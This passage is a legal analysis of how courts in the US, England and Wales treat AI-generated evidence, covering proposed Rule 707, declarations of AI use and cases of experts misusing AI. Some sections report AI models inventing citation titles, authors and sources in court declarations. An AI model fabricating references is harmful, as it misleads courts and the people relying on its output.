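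Ministers' main objection to changing the burden of proof has been practical. In a 2024 statement in Parallel Parliament's collection of Baroness Kidron's contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill, the government said that nearly all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a new burden could impede prosecutors. This objection is strong if the prosecution would have to prove that every phone and till was working, but weaker if the requirement applied only to complex software or only when a defendant raised a specific doubt. Probable Futures, an academic group, proposed three levels of scrutiny, with complex probabilistic systems in a different category from regulated devices that follow fixed rules.

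In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Her amendment would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew it after the minister promised to pursue the issue through court rules. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests. Parallel Parliament also records that Lord Beamish told the House the Post Office was opposing an appeal over Capture, the branch accounting program that preceded Horizon.

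The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it approved a draft of the promised rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Members had also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The draft looked modest, since it was meant to promote compliance with existing conditions on hearsay in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of those conditions, in section 129, requires proof that any information a person supplied was accurate if a machine's output depends on it. That could help with a mistyped figure, but it would not have exposed a fault in Horizon itself. Section 129 also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set.

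The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, left the hearsay rules unchanged. At that point, a defendant who suspected a fault in a program still had to find some evidence of it before the prosecution had to prove that the program worked.

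## What courts require before admitting an automated analysis

In a US federal court, the test for an automated analysis depends partly on who presents it. In the earlier hostile-workplace example, an AI model labelled 20,000 emails as hostile or harmless, and someone compared the counts for men and women. If an economist testifies to that comparison, the judge must find it reliable before the jury hears it. If a paralegal testifies only that they ran the program and printed the result, the judge may apply a much weaker test.

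### An expert who used AI

An economist who uses AI can still testify, but must meet the same standard as any other expert under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. The judge looks at the data, the method and how the economist applied it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it.

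A judge deciding whether to admit a comparison between groups needs the model's error rate for each group. The model in the example labelled 96% of the emails correctly, but it missed more of the hostile emails to women than to men, and so showed a difference that did not exist. A judge who asked only for the overall error rate would be told 4% and might well admit the comparison. The economist can estimate the rate for each group by having people label a random sample of the emails to men and another of the emails to women.

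### Output without an expert

The party offering an automated analysis must first show that it is authentic, meaning that it is what the party claims it is. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to reach that conclusion. For the output of a process, the party can describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate from a qualified person can replace live testimony.

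The same analysis can fail the test for expert testimony and still pass the test for authentication. A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that the labelling was reliable has to exclude the economist's testimony, because Rule 702 requires reliability to be more likely than not. The same judge could still accept the printout as authentic, because a reasonable jury might take a more favourable view of the labelling.

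A certificate from an IT manager might establish that the model ran normally and produced this count from these emails, but it would not show that the model can detect innuendo. Under the committee note to Rule 902(13), which Furman quotes, a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". To make that objection, the opponent has to know enough about the model to explain why the count may be unreliable.

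An opponent might also invoke Rule 701, which limits lay opinions. The rule should stop the paralegal from telling the jury that the labels are accurate, but it might not exclude the printout, because the paralegal can hand it over without expressing any opinion.

### The 2025 draft of Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Furman's committee considered amending Rule 702 instead. It decided against this because it had recently amended that rule, in 2023, and because a provision about machines would be out of place in a rule that covers every kind of expert.

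The 2025 draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert. This evidence had to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the rule would have applied to a witness giving the same evidence. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report, in a malpractice case, that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. The draft exempted simple instruments, such as the electric scales and blood pressure machines mentioned in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

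The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in its May 2026 agenda that it received more than 70 written comments and heard witnesses at two hearings.

Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise, pointed out that the term literally includes an ordinary computer printout. The criticism was fair but somewhat overstated, since the draft rule applied only to output that would need an expert if a person testified to it, which a printed list of salaries would not. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face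 Decisive Votes*.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) also argued that the draft would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. A rule for AI evidence offered without an expert could look like permission to do without one. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

Other commenters wanted parties to give advance notice of AI evidence. Some also wanted requirements written specifically for machines rather than borrowed from Rule 702. According to the committee's report, the drawback of separate requirements is that the same AI output would face one set of rules if an expert presented it and another if no expert did. A party could then choose the easier route.

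### The May 2026 redraft

In May 2026 the committee settled on a revised text that replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence". The proponent would still have to satisfy Rule 702 and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The proponent would also have to give the opponent reasonable notice, early enough for a fair chance to respond. The rule would not apply to facts that a court may judicially notice because nobody can reasonably dispute them.

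The committee took its definition of AI from a 2020 statute. It covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This may still be too broad, because a spreadsheet that extends a sales trend into next year makes a prediction, and a business may act on it. It is also unclear whether a result is "a product of" AI when a chat assistant writes a program to calculate average pay, since ordinary code does the arithmetic. The rule is probably better read as covering the result, because the AI may have decided whom to count.

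The draft committee note lists factors for a judge to consider:

- whether the inputs were good enough for a valid result, including whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through research licences;
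- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, including what a human expert would have to disclose.

These factors suit some tools better than others. Training data matter a great deal when a model labels emails, because it may never have seen a particular warehouse's slang. They matter much less when an assistant writes code to average a column of salaries, and a judge who focused on them could overlook a line of code that drops part-timers. For code like this, the factor on reproducing the output is more useful. An expert can rerun saved code even after the vendor has withdrawn the model that wrote it, but may get a different answer by typing the old prompt into a new model.

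The note also deals with systems that nobody can explain. A judge should usually find that their reliability has not been established, but an expert can overcome this by showing how the developer trained the system and that validation studies found few errors. The number of tests then matters. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is roughly

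3 / n

so 100 perfect results are consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. Both limits assume that the test cases resemble the one in court.

Even if an expert persuades the judge before trial, the jury might see only the output. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* therefore asks whether admitted AI evidence can be meaningfully tested at trial without a sponsoring expert to cross-examine. The committee expects opponents to call their own experts or point out contradictions. For example, an opponent could run the same prompt five times and show the jury five different pay gaps.

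The note also suggests having judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such a warning is unlikely to make up for the lack of cross-examination. Marketers in the earlier experiment saw a similar warning on every task and still missed flaws, and jurors have even less to check the output against.

### Where the proposal stands

The committee did not send the redraft forward. It agreed that the changes were large enough to require a new round of public comment, but wanted technology experts to examine the text at its autumn meeting first. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a new rule must also pass the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect.

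The autumn meeting took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its opening panel, on deepfakes, where an OpenAI lawyer doubted that there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. It is unclear whether the members decided anything about Rule 707. The proposal may never become law, since lawyers and judges have protested the judiciary's attempts to write AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

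The committee's other AI proposal, draft Rule 901(c), would not fill the gap. Under it, if an opponent produced enough evidence that an item was an AI fabrication, the proponent would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. That would help against an invented payslip. But if an AI assistant calculated a pay table from the real payroll and wrongly left out everyone without a bonus, the table would still be authentic, so the rule would not help.

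### Whether courts need a new rule

Supporters of a new rule argue that a party should not be able to avoid the reliability test by offering an AI analysis without an expert witness. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* sets out the view that AI outputs often function like expert testimony and should therefore meet the same standard. The need is greatest in criminal cases, where a defendant may have neither the money to hire a statistician nor enough information to object.

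Opponents of the rule reply that examples of the problem are hard to find. In written testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law up to January 2026 and finding no attempt to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert. This is useful evidence, but the search would miss printouts that nobody objected to, because judges have no reason to write opinions about them. Brinsa makes the same point about deepfakes. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake, but the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned.

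The Department of Justice maintains that the existing rules already cover AI evidence. A judge can keep out misleading evidence under Rule 403, refuse to let a lay witness give an expert opinion, or require the proponent to call an expert. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that dozens of public comments criticised the first draft as overbroad, premature or likely to cause too many side disputes. Those disputes could include whether a given program counts as AI. There is also a good practical reason to wait, because a definition written in 2026 may fit poorly by the time it takes effect. But existing rules protect a party only if the judge reads them broadly, and judges may disagree about whether Rule 702 covers a printout.

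Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, because an expert can explain under oath why an analyst applied a program to a particular payroll, whether part-timers belonged in it, and what the result would have been without them. A validation study doesn't answer those questions. However, the cost of an expert would fall unevenly. A defendant in the kind of fraud trial imagined in Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* might have an AI-produced analysis that undermines the prosecution but no money for someone to present it. The redraft's exception could help that defendant, although "exceptional circumstances" is a demanding standard and the defendant would also need other convincing proof of reliability.

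In October 2026, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposed a different approach, treating AI statements as hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the opponent cannot cross-examine whoever made it. The federal rules currently define the maker of a statement as a person, so the hearsay rule does not cover a machine's output.

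There is a strong argument for extending the hearsay rule to statements generated by AI. When an assistant writes that "women earn 12% less and the difference is significant", the sentence serves the same purpose as a note from an analyst who never comes to court. It may reflect a misreading of the question or the data, or use ambiguous words, and nobody can cross-examine the assistant about it under oath. A hearsay rule would also exclude such statements by default, and could cover simple factual claims that would fall outside Rule 707 because they need no expertise.

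Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts treat a dead analyst's note as hearsay even though nobody can cross-examine the analyst, which weakens that objection. The exceptions to the rule are a more serious problem. An employer that runs the same AI pay report every month might call it a business record, although running a faulty program regularly does not make it accurate. Under Rule 703, an economist could also rely on the output, even if it is inadmissible hearsay, as long as other experts in the field would reasonably do so.

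The proposal might have much larger effects in criminal cases. In *Smith v. Arizona*, the Supreme Court limited when experts can pass on an absent analyst's testimonial statements. Furman reports that most lower courts that have considered the point read the decision as also barring experts from relying on such statements. If judges extended this to AI statements, prosecutors could lose evidence that no available witness could make admissible. That would protect defendants from bad software, but it could also exclude a well-validated DNA analysis.

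The redraft suits statistics best of the four approaches. It applies the same test to an analysis whether or not an expert presents it, and it lets a judge accept strong validation in a rare case. But it would not affect most pay charts, because they usually reach the jury with an expert or as summaries of business records.

### Charts and summaries

Most descriptive outputs reach US federal juries under Rule 1006, as summaries of voluminous records, or under Rule 107, as illustrative aids that are not themselves evidence.

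Under Rule 1006, the records underlying a chart must be admissible, but the proponent does not have to put them in evidence. The central issue is whether the chart represents them accurately. According to the 2024 committee note, a judge may exclude an inaccurate or argumentative summary using Rule 403, which weighs the value of evidence against risks such as unfair prejudice. An AI assistant asked for "a chart for our pay discrimination case" might title it "Systematic underpayment of women". Even if the bars are correct, the lawyer should change the title, because the payroll records contain only salaries, and "systematic underpayment" is a conclusion drawn from them.

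Under Rule 107, a judge may allow an illustrative aid, such as a chart, if its usefulness is not substantially outweighed by dangers such as misleading the jury. Suppose average pay is $50,000 for men and $47,000 for women. If the chart's vertical axis starts at $46,000, the men's bar is four times as tall as the women's, though women earn only 6% less. A judge could require an axis that starts at zero. When practicable, the party presenting the aid must put it into the court record so that an appeal court can see what the jurors saw.

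As a rough test, an automated analysis is a summary rather than expert evidence if a careful clerk with enough time could produce the same result from the records by following written instructions.

| Output | Likely route | What the judge needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay by sex from thousands of payroll entries | Rule 1006 | Does the table match the records? |
| A bar chart to help jurors follow an economist's testimony | Rule 107 | Does it help more than it misleads? |
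| A statement that the pay gap is statistically significant | Expert, Rule 702 | Is the method reliable, and does it suit these data? |
| A count of emails that an AI model labelled hostile | Probably an expert, Rule 702 | How often is the model wrong for each sex? |

The last row is open to argument. The count summarises the model's judgements, because the model supplied the labels and they do not appear in the emails. A lawyer could still call the count a summary of the emails, and a clerk could do the counting.

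The clerk test can also miss a disputed choice hidden in written instructions. A clerk could follow the instruction "Average the salaries of everyone who appears in both files," but if one file is the payroll and the other lists bonuses, the result leaves out every employee without a bonus. The opponent can find the omission by recalculating the table from the payroll. An opponent without a statistician can still compare the headcounts in the payroll and the table. A large shortfall in the table gives the judge a concrete reason to question the chart before the jury sees it.

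In May 2026 the committee also recommended publishing a proposed amendment to Rule 104(a). Under the amendment, the party offering evidence must generally prove, on the balance of probabilities, the facts that make it admissible. The Supreme Court adopted that standard in 1987, but it is not in the rule's text, and some courts have overlooked it. Adding it to the text would make it harder for that party to argue that doubts about whether a chart matches the payroll are simply for the jury.

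State courts have their own rules. The Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025), for example, put Rules 107 and 1006 on its December 2025 agenda, along with the federal proposal for Rule 707.

### Declarations of AI use in England and Wales

In English civil courts, judges already control whether a party may call an expert, and they usually decide for themselves how much weight the evidence deserves. The debate has therefore focused more on whether people who prepare court documents should declare that they used AI than on a new test for admitting AI output.

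The Civil Justice Council published its final report, *Use of AI for the Preparation of Court Documents*, on 29 October 2026. For experts, the relevant question is whether AI shaped the substance of the expert's report. A model that labelled the emails, chose which employees to compare or drafted the conclusions would do so, but software that transcribes an interview or corrects spelling normally would not.

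A useful declaration has to state whether AI shaped the report and how. The economist in the promotion case could state in three sentences that a named assistant wrote the code for the promotion rates, that the economist chose the comparison and the statistical test, and that a colleague recomputed both rates from the personnel file. "AI tools assisted in the preparation of this report" is too vague, because it would be true whether the economist used AI only to check spelling or relied on it without ever opening the data.

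The Council treats lawyers' advocacy documents differently from expert reports. A skeleton argument, the written outline of a party's case, tries to persuade the judge and is not evidence. A lawyer is already responsible for it, and the judge can read the cited cases and reject the reasoning. An expert's report offers an opinion that the judge may be unable to work out independently, so it matters more whose opinion it is. The distinction is less clear when a lawyer puts an AI-made chart into a skeleton argument, where it can influence the judge without any declaration. The simplest safeguard is to cite the evidence behind each figure.

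The Council's report is a recommendation and does not bind experts unless the rule-makers adopt it, though experts can already make such a declaration. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November.

### Whether declarations improve scrutiny

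If an expert declares that AI labelled the emails, an opposing party in England can put written questions to the expert about how people checked the labels. Without the declaration, that party may assume that a person read the emails. Declarations also make concealment riskier, because an expert who falsely denies using AI has made a false statement to the court.

A declaration that an expert used AI will become less informative as AI use spreads, unless it includes details that differ between careful and careless experts. Suppose 10% of reports prepared with AI contain a serious statistical error, compared with 5% of other reports. If one expert in five uses AI, a reader who knows nothing about a particular report should put the risk at 6%, and a bare declaration raises it to 10%. If 95% of experts use AI, the declaration raises the risk only from 9.75% to 10%.

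Experiments on other kinds of AI output suggest that details help more than warnings. In the earlier study of statements about a shopping website, people were less inclined to believe false statements when they also saw the code and its results. Declaring only that AI was involved resembles a general warning, whereas adding the code, the number of records at each step and an account of the checks gives the reader something to test. None of these experiments involved judges or declarations, so the comparison is indirect.

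Declarations might be more useful to the person who writes them. An economist who has to explain how the assistant chose its comparison group must first learn how it did so. In the 2000 experiment on accountability, people were less likely to rely on automation uncritically when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Having to describe each check before signing could plausibly affect an expert in the same way, but this is less likely if the expert pastes a standard sentence into every report.

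Disclosure rules also have drawbacks. An opponent may use an honest declaration to attack a sound analysis, which gives experts a reason to describe their AI use as vaguely as possible. Differing local rules add confusion. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Use in Law Practice Needs Common Sense Not More Court Rules*, the legal journalist Robert Ambrogi criticises a "Babel-like approach" in which individual American courts adopt their own requirements. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, reports on a panel where three judges discussed where disclosure rules fall short.

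A rule-maker could reduce these drawbacks by asking for the same few facts in every expert report, whether or not the expert used AI: who or what chose the comparison, which records the analysis excluded, and how someone checked the main figures. An honest expert who used AI would then face no extra suspicion, and an economist who had removed employees from the data by hand would have to disclose that too.

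## Who answers when the analysis is wrong

When an automated analysis is wrong, a judge can exclude it, disbelieve the expert or make someone pay for the wasted time. The outcome has depended largely on what the person did with the software. Few of the American rulings on experts and AI concern statistics. One is about how to attach an axe head, and some of the best-known are about invented references.

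### A damages figure the expert could not explain

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), heard in the Surrogate's Court, Saratoga County, New York, a man argued that his aunt, who managed his trust, should have sold a property in the Bahamas years earlier. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming she had sold it in 2004 and put $250,000 into a Vanguard index fund. As described earlier, Ranson had cross-checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot and could not explain its answers.

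On a court computer, the judge asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. It gave $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The same question on two other court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge accepted that the differences were not large but thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability.

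This was a weak test. The three answers are within about 0.3% of one another, which is close enough for most damages estimates if they are right. The judge could have checked them by calculating the value from the fund's published returns, but he did not.

Ranson's starting date mattered far more. The court found that the trust had no control of the property until January 2008. At the growth rate implied by Copilot's first answer, about 8.6% a year, investing the same $250,000 in 2008 instead of 2004 would lower the final value by more than $200,000. Ranson also left the property's 2022 sale for $485,000 out of his damages calculation. The court rejected his figures for reasons like these before it discussed Copilot, so *Weber* doesn't show that a court will reject a sound calculation because an expert cross-checked it with AI.

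The court also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should be subject to a *Frye* hearing on whether the relevant field accepts the method. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises this as an unnecessary special rule for AI, since experts already have to show how they reached their conclusions. The criticism is persuasive, because an expert who could not say which formula he had typed into a spreadsheet would have had the same problem.

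The judge did not penalise Ranson or the lawyer, and added in a footnote that he was not suggesting anyone had behaved unethically. The client bore the cost, having assigned $70,000 of his next trust payment to cover legal expenses, including $25,117.50 for Ranson.

Sometimes the other side never gets a calculation to examine. In a California injury case, the defence's life care planner, who estimates the cost of an injured person's future care, admitted under cross-examination that she had used ChatGPT and a hospital chatbot to estimate medical expenses. According to HHJ Trial Attorneys (2025), the firm that won a $10 million verdict for the claimant, she also said that the defence lawyers had told her not to write a report. If the winning side's account is accurate, the defence lawyers share responsibility for the fact that nobody could check her estimates before trial.

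### False references in two declarations

*Concord Music v. Anthropic* involved statistics, although the mistake was in a reference. Music publishers were suing Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over song lyrics. The court had decided that Anthropic should produce a statistically significant sample of users' prompts and Claude's replies. In *Chen Decl. ISO Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025), Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, proposed a random sample of 1 million records and noted that a rare event could easily occur in as few as 0.01% of user interactions.

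For an event that rare, the 95% margin of error, as a proportion of the estimated rate, is roughly

1.96 / √(number of relevant records expected in the sample)

A million records would contain about 100 relevant ones, which gives a margin of about 20% either way. The publishers wanted 25 million records, which would cut the margin to about 4%. The judge ordered 5 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). That gives a margin of about 9%. At the hearing, she had indicated that the 25% margin Chen supported was probably "too large", according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*.

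Chen's declaration also cited an article with the wrong title and authors. One of Anthropic's outside lawyers had used Claude to format the reference. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude kept the correct link, volume, page numbers and year but made up the title and authors. The lawyers' manual check missed this. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, the court struck the paragraph containing the reference and counted the incident against the credibility of the whole declaration. The error therefore hurt Chen's credibility, even though it came from a lawyer's formatting and did not affect the arithmetic of the sample sizes.

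In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dealt with an expert's own mistake. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor of communication, gave a declaration for the state in a dispute over its law against political deepfakes. He had asked GPT-4o to turn his bullet points into paragraphs, with "[cite]" marking where he still needed to add references (Dechert, 2024). The model replaced these reminders with invented sources. Hancock missed them in his review, and the state filed a declaration that cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third.

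The judge accepted that the mistake was innocent and that Hancock's main points might be correct. But she excluded his entire declaration because he had signed it under penalty of perjury, and she did not let the state file a corrected version. She was troubled that Hancock normally checked references with software when writing academic articles but had not done so for a court. An order from the same day, listed in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, still denied the injunction that the law's opponents wanted.

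Dyer and colleagues say the penalty in *Concord* was lighter because the faulty reference linked to a real article. They also describe *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah federal case about medical billing. A deposition (sworn questioning before trial) revealed that the plaintiffs' expert had used ChatGPT to help draft his report, which apparently contained many misquotations. The plaintiffs tried to replace him, and the defendants asked for costs. The case ended in September 2025, without objection from either side, before the judge ruled on either request.

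References to invented articles are much easier to discover than wrong statistics, so courts may punish them more often, even when the statistics do more harm.

### Asking ChatGPT afterwards

In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York allowed an expert to testify even though he had used ChatGPT. The head of a splitting maul, a heavy axe for firewood, had come off and injured the maul's owner. The owner's expert, Mark Lehnert, who had decades of experience designing and manufacturing power tools, concluded that the maker should have secured the head with a metal pin as well as adhesive. After writing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head to a handle and was "quite amazed" that the answer agreed with him.

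The judge saw little risk that the tool had impaired Lehnert's judgement, since he had formed his opinion first and had not relied on the answer. But the answer also added little support, because Lehnert's report already identified mauls on sale with such a pin, which is better evidence that the design is practical.

An economist who calculates a pay gap and then asks an AI assistant to confirm it is in a similar position, provided the economist can prove that the calculation came first. The *Ferlito* court relied on Lehnert's testimony about the order. A dated copy of the calculation would be more convincing, especially if the chat shows that the economist changed something afterwards.

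### The 3M case

The most embarrassing prompts so far come from a Texas engineering case. The expert gave an opinion, rather than a statistical analysis, on whether a company had met its standard of care. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a 2020 explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Flammable gas had leaked from a hose. The plaintiffs alleged that 3M had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly.

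3M hired an expert, Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering, for a $90,000 report. *Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* (Irish Legal News) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers became suspicious when they saw a document called "Citation Overlay", which they recognised as AI output. His deposition stopped for three hours while someone collected his ChatGPT logs, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). The logs ran to 350 pages.

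Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault" for the blast. He also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" Large parts of the final report were identical to ChatGPT's first version.

3M then tried to disqualify its own expert, but the plaintiffs called him as a witness. He admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report and defended his credentials. Irish Legal News puts the share at 85 to 90%, while CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* attributes a figure of more than 80% to the plaintiffs. Knighthawk has objected to the coverage of the case, and some of the published details come from the lawyers who opposed its client.

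The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded the plaintiffs about $61.5 million. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. Nothing published about the verdict shows that the AI use caused it. In another trial over the same explosion, jurors found 3M 49% responsible, according to an EZ Newswire release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The two juries presumably heard different evidence, but 3M's share of the fault was lower in the trial with the ChatGPT report.

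The prompts show that the expert asked for a conclusion before the analysis. In the earlier experiments with AI analysts, such instructions shifted statistical results while the reports still looked sound. If an economist asks an assistant to "show that the pay gap is zero", the opponent can question the economist about that sentence in court, but still needs the payroll data to prove that the gap isn't zero.

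### Which prompts and drafts an opponent can obtain

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 governs discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side obtains information from the other. The rule requires a party that hires an expert to testify to give the opponent a report containing the expert's opinions, "the basis and reasons for them", and the facts or data the expert considered. Since 2010 it has also protected drafts of the report and most messages between the expert and the lawyer from disclosure. The opponent can still see messages about the expert's pay, data from the lawyer that the expert considered, and assumptions from the lawyer that the expert relied on.

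The people who wrote those rules did not have chat assistants in mind. The main ruling on an expert's prompts comes from a Connecticut case in which the Conservation Law Foundation is suing Shell over a fuel terminal. The foundation's expert, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, and her research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find relevant documents among those Shell had handed over. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026). He held that an expert's methodology is open to discovery and that choosing which documents to read is part of it.

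The foundation said that the parties had agreed to protect the experts' "notes, drafts, or communications", but the magistrate judge did not think the agreement clearly covered prompts. The foundation also argued that Oreskes had used only search terms, which it had already disclosed. Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) responds that a language model receives a whole instruction, such as "tell me if this document discusses sea-level rise", of which the search term is only part.

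In November 2026 a district judge upheld the order and added a second reason. He held that prompts used to select an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions, so they belong in her report (Minerva26, *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, 2026). The foundation has until 18 December to comply.

The wording of such a prompt can skew the evidence an expert sees. Suppose a company has 1,000 memos that accept a risk and 1,000 that doubt it. A prompt asking for "documents showing that the company knew" might find 900 of the first kind and 300 of the second. An expert who reads all 1,200 will find that 75% accept the risk, when the true figure is 50%. Reading them more carefully would not reveal the error, because it comes from the 800 memos the search missed.

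| Material | Can the opponent obtain it in federal court? |
|---|---|
| Data the testifying expert considered | Yes |
| Prompts that selected the expert's documents | Yes, according to the Connecticut court |
| Prompts that ran the expert's statistical analysis | Probably, by the same reasoning |
| Drafts of the expert's report | Usually not |
| A chat in which the assistant both analysed data and drafted text | Unsettled |
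| Prompts by a consultant who will not testify | Only in exceptional circumstances |
| The lawyer's own prompts in preparing the case | Usually not |

The hardest case is a chat that mixes drafting with methodology. An expert may ask an assistant to run a regression, then shorten a paragraph, then rerun the regression without part-time workers. The second request is drafting, and the other two are methodology. A court could order the expert to produce the log with the drafting removed, but someone would have to classify each request. Mayer Brown points out that existing law does not clearly separate prompts that shape an expert's method from preliminary research that the expert discarded. For a statistical analysis, the discarded runs may be the most important part of the log.

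Nobody kept a complete record of the prompts in the Connecticut case. If a party loses electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it for a lawsuit, and the information cannot be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to remedy the harm. The harshest measures, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost material was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. Other courts do not have to follow the Connecticut ruling, and it does not settle what happens when an AI assistant deletes chats automatically.

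Courts treat other people's prompts differently. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) finds that judges are applying the usual tests for confidential legal material, such as whether someone prepared it for litigation. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* recounts that in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself kept her ChatGPT conversations private because they reflected her own thinking about the case. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant who used a public chatbot without his lawyer's direction received no such protection.

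Giving a tool access to data can also break a court order. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports a ruling of 2 December 2026 in *Airbnb v. Tillman*. The defendant, who had no lawyer, let OpenAI's Codex agent work in a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files to it, and that the defendant should first have certified the safeguards required by the court's protective order. An economist who gives an agent access to an employer's payroll data could make the same mistake.

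### What the expert can lose

Suppose the assistant in the pay case drops the 360 employees who received no bonus, and the economist signs the report without checking that the table includes as many employees as the payroll. If the judge finds out, the most likely penalty is exclusion of the evidence. The economist loses some reputation, and perhaps future work, but the women who needed the evidence bear most of the loss.

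In England and Wales, clients can sue their own expert witnesses for negligence. The UK Supreme Court ended experts' immunity from such claims in *Jones v Kaney* (2011), by five votes to two. Paul Jones, a motorcyclist injured in a crash, had hired the psychologist Sue Kaney, who initially thought he had post-traumatic stress disorder. She then signed a joint statement, written by the other side's expert, that he did not have it and had been deceptive. According to Jones, she later said that the statement did not reflect what she had agreed and that she had felt under pressure to sign. He settled for much less than he had hoped. An economist who signs findings drafted by an AI assistant similarly adopts text that he or she did not write.

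The court decided only that Jones could sue, not whether Kaney had been negligent. A client has to prove that the expert fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused a loss. If a £500,000 claim had a 40% chance of success and the expert's mistake reduced that chance to 10%, the loss is worth about £150,000. *Jones v Kaney* lets clients sue their own experts, but it does not give the employer a claim against the women's economist, even if the employer spent a lot of money disproving the table.

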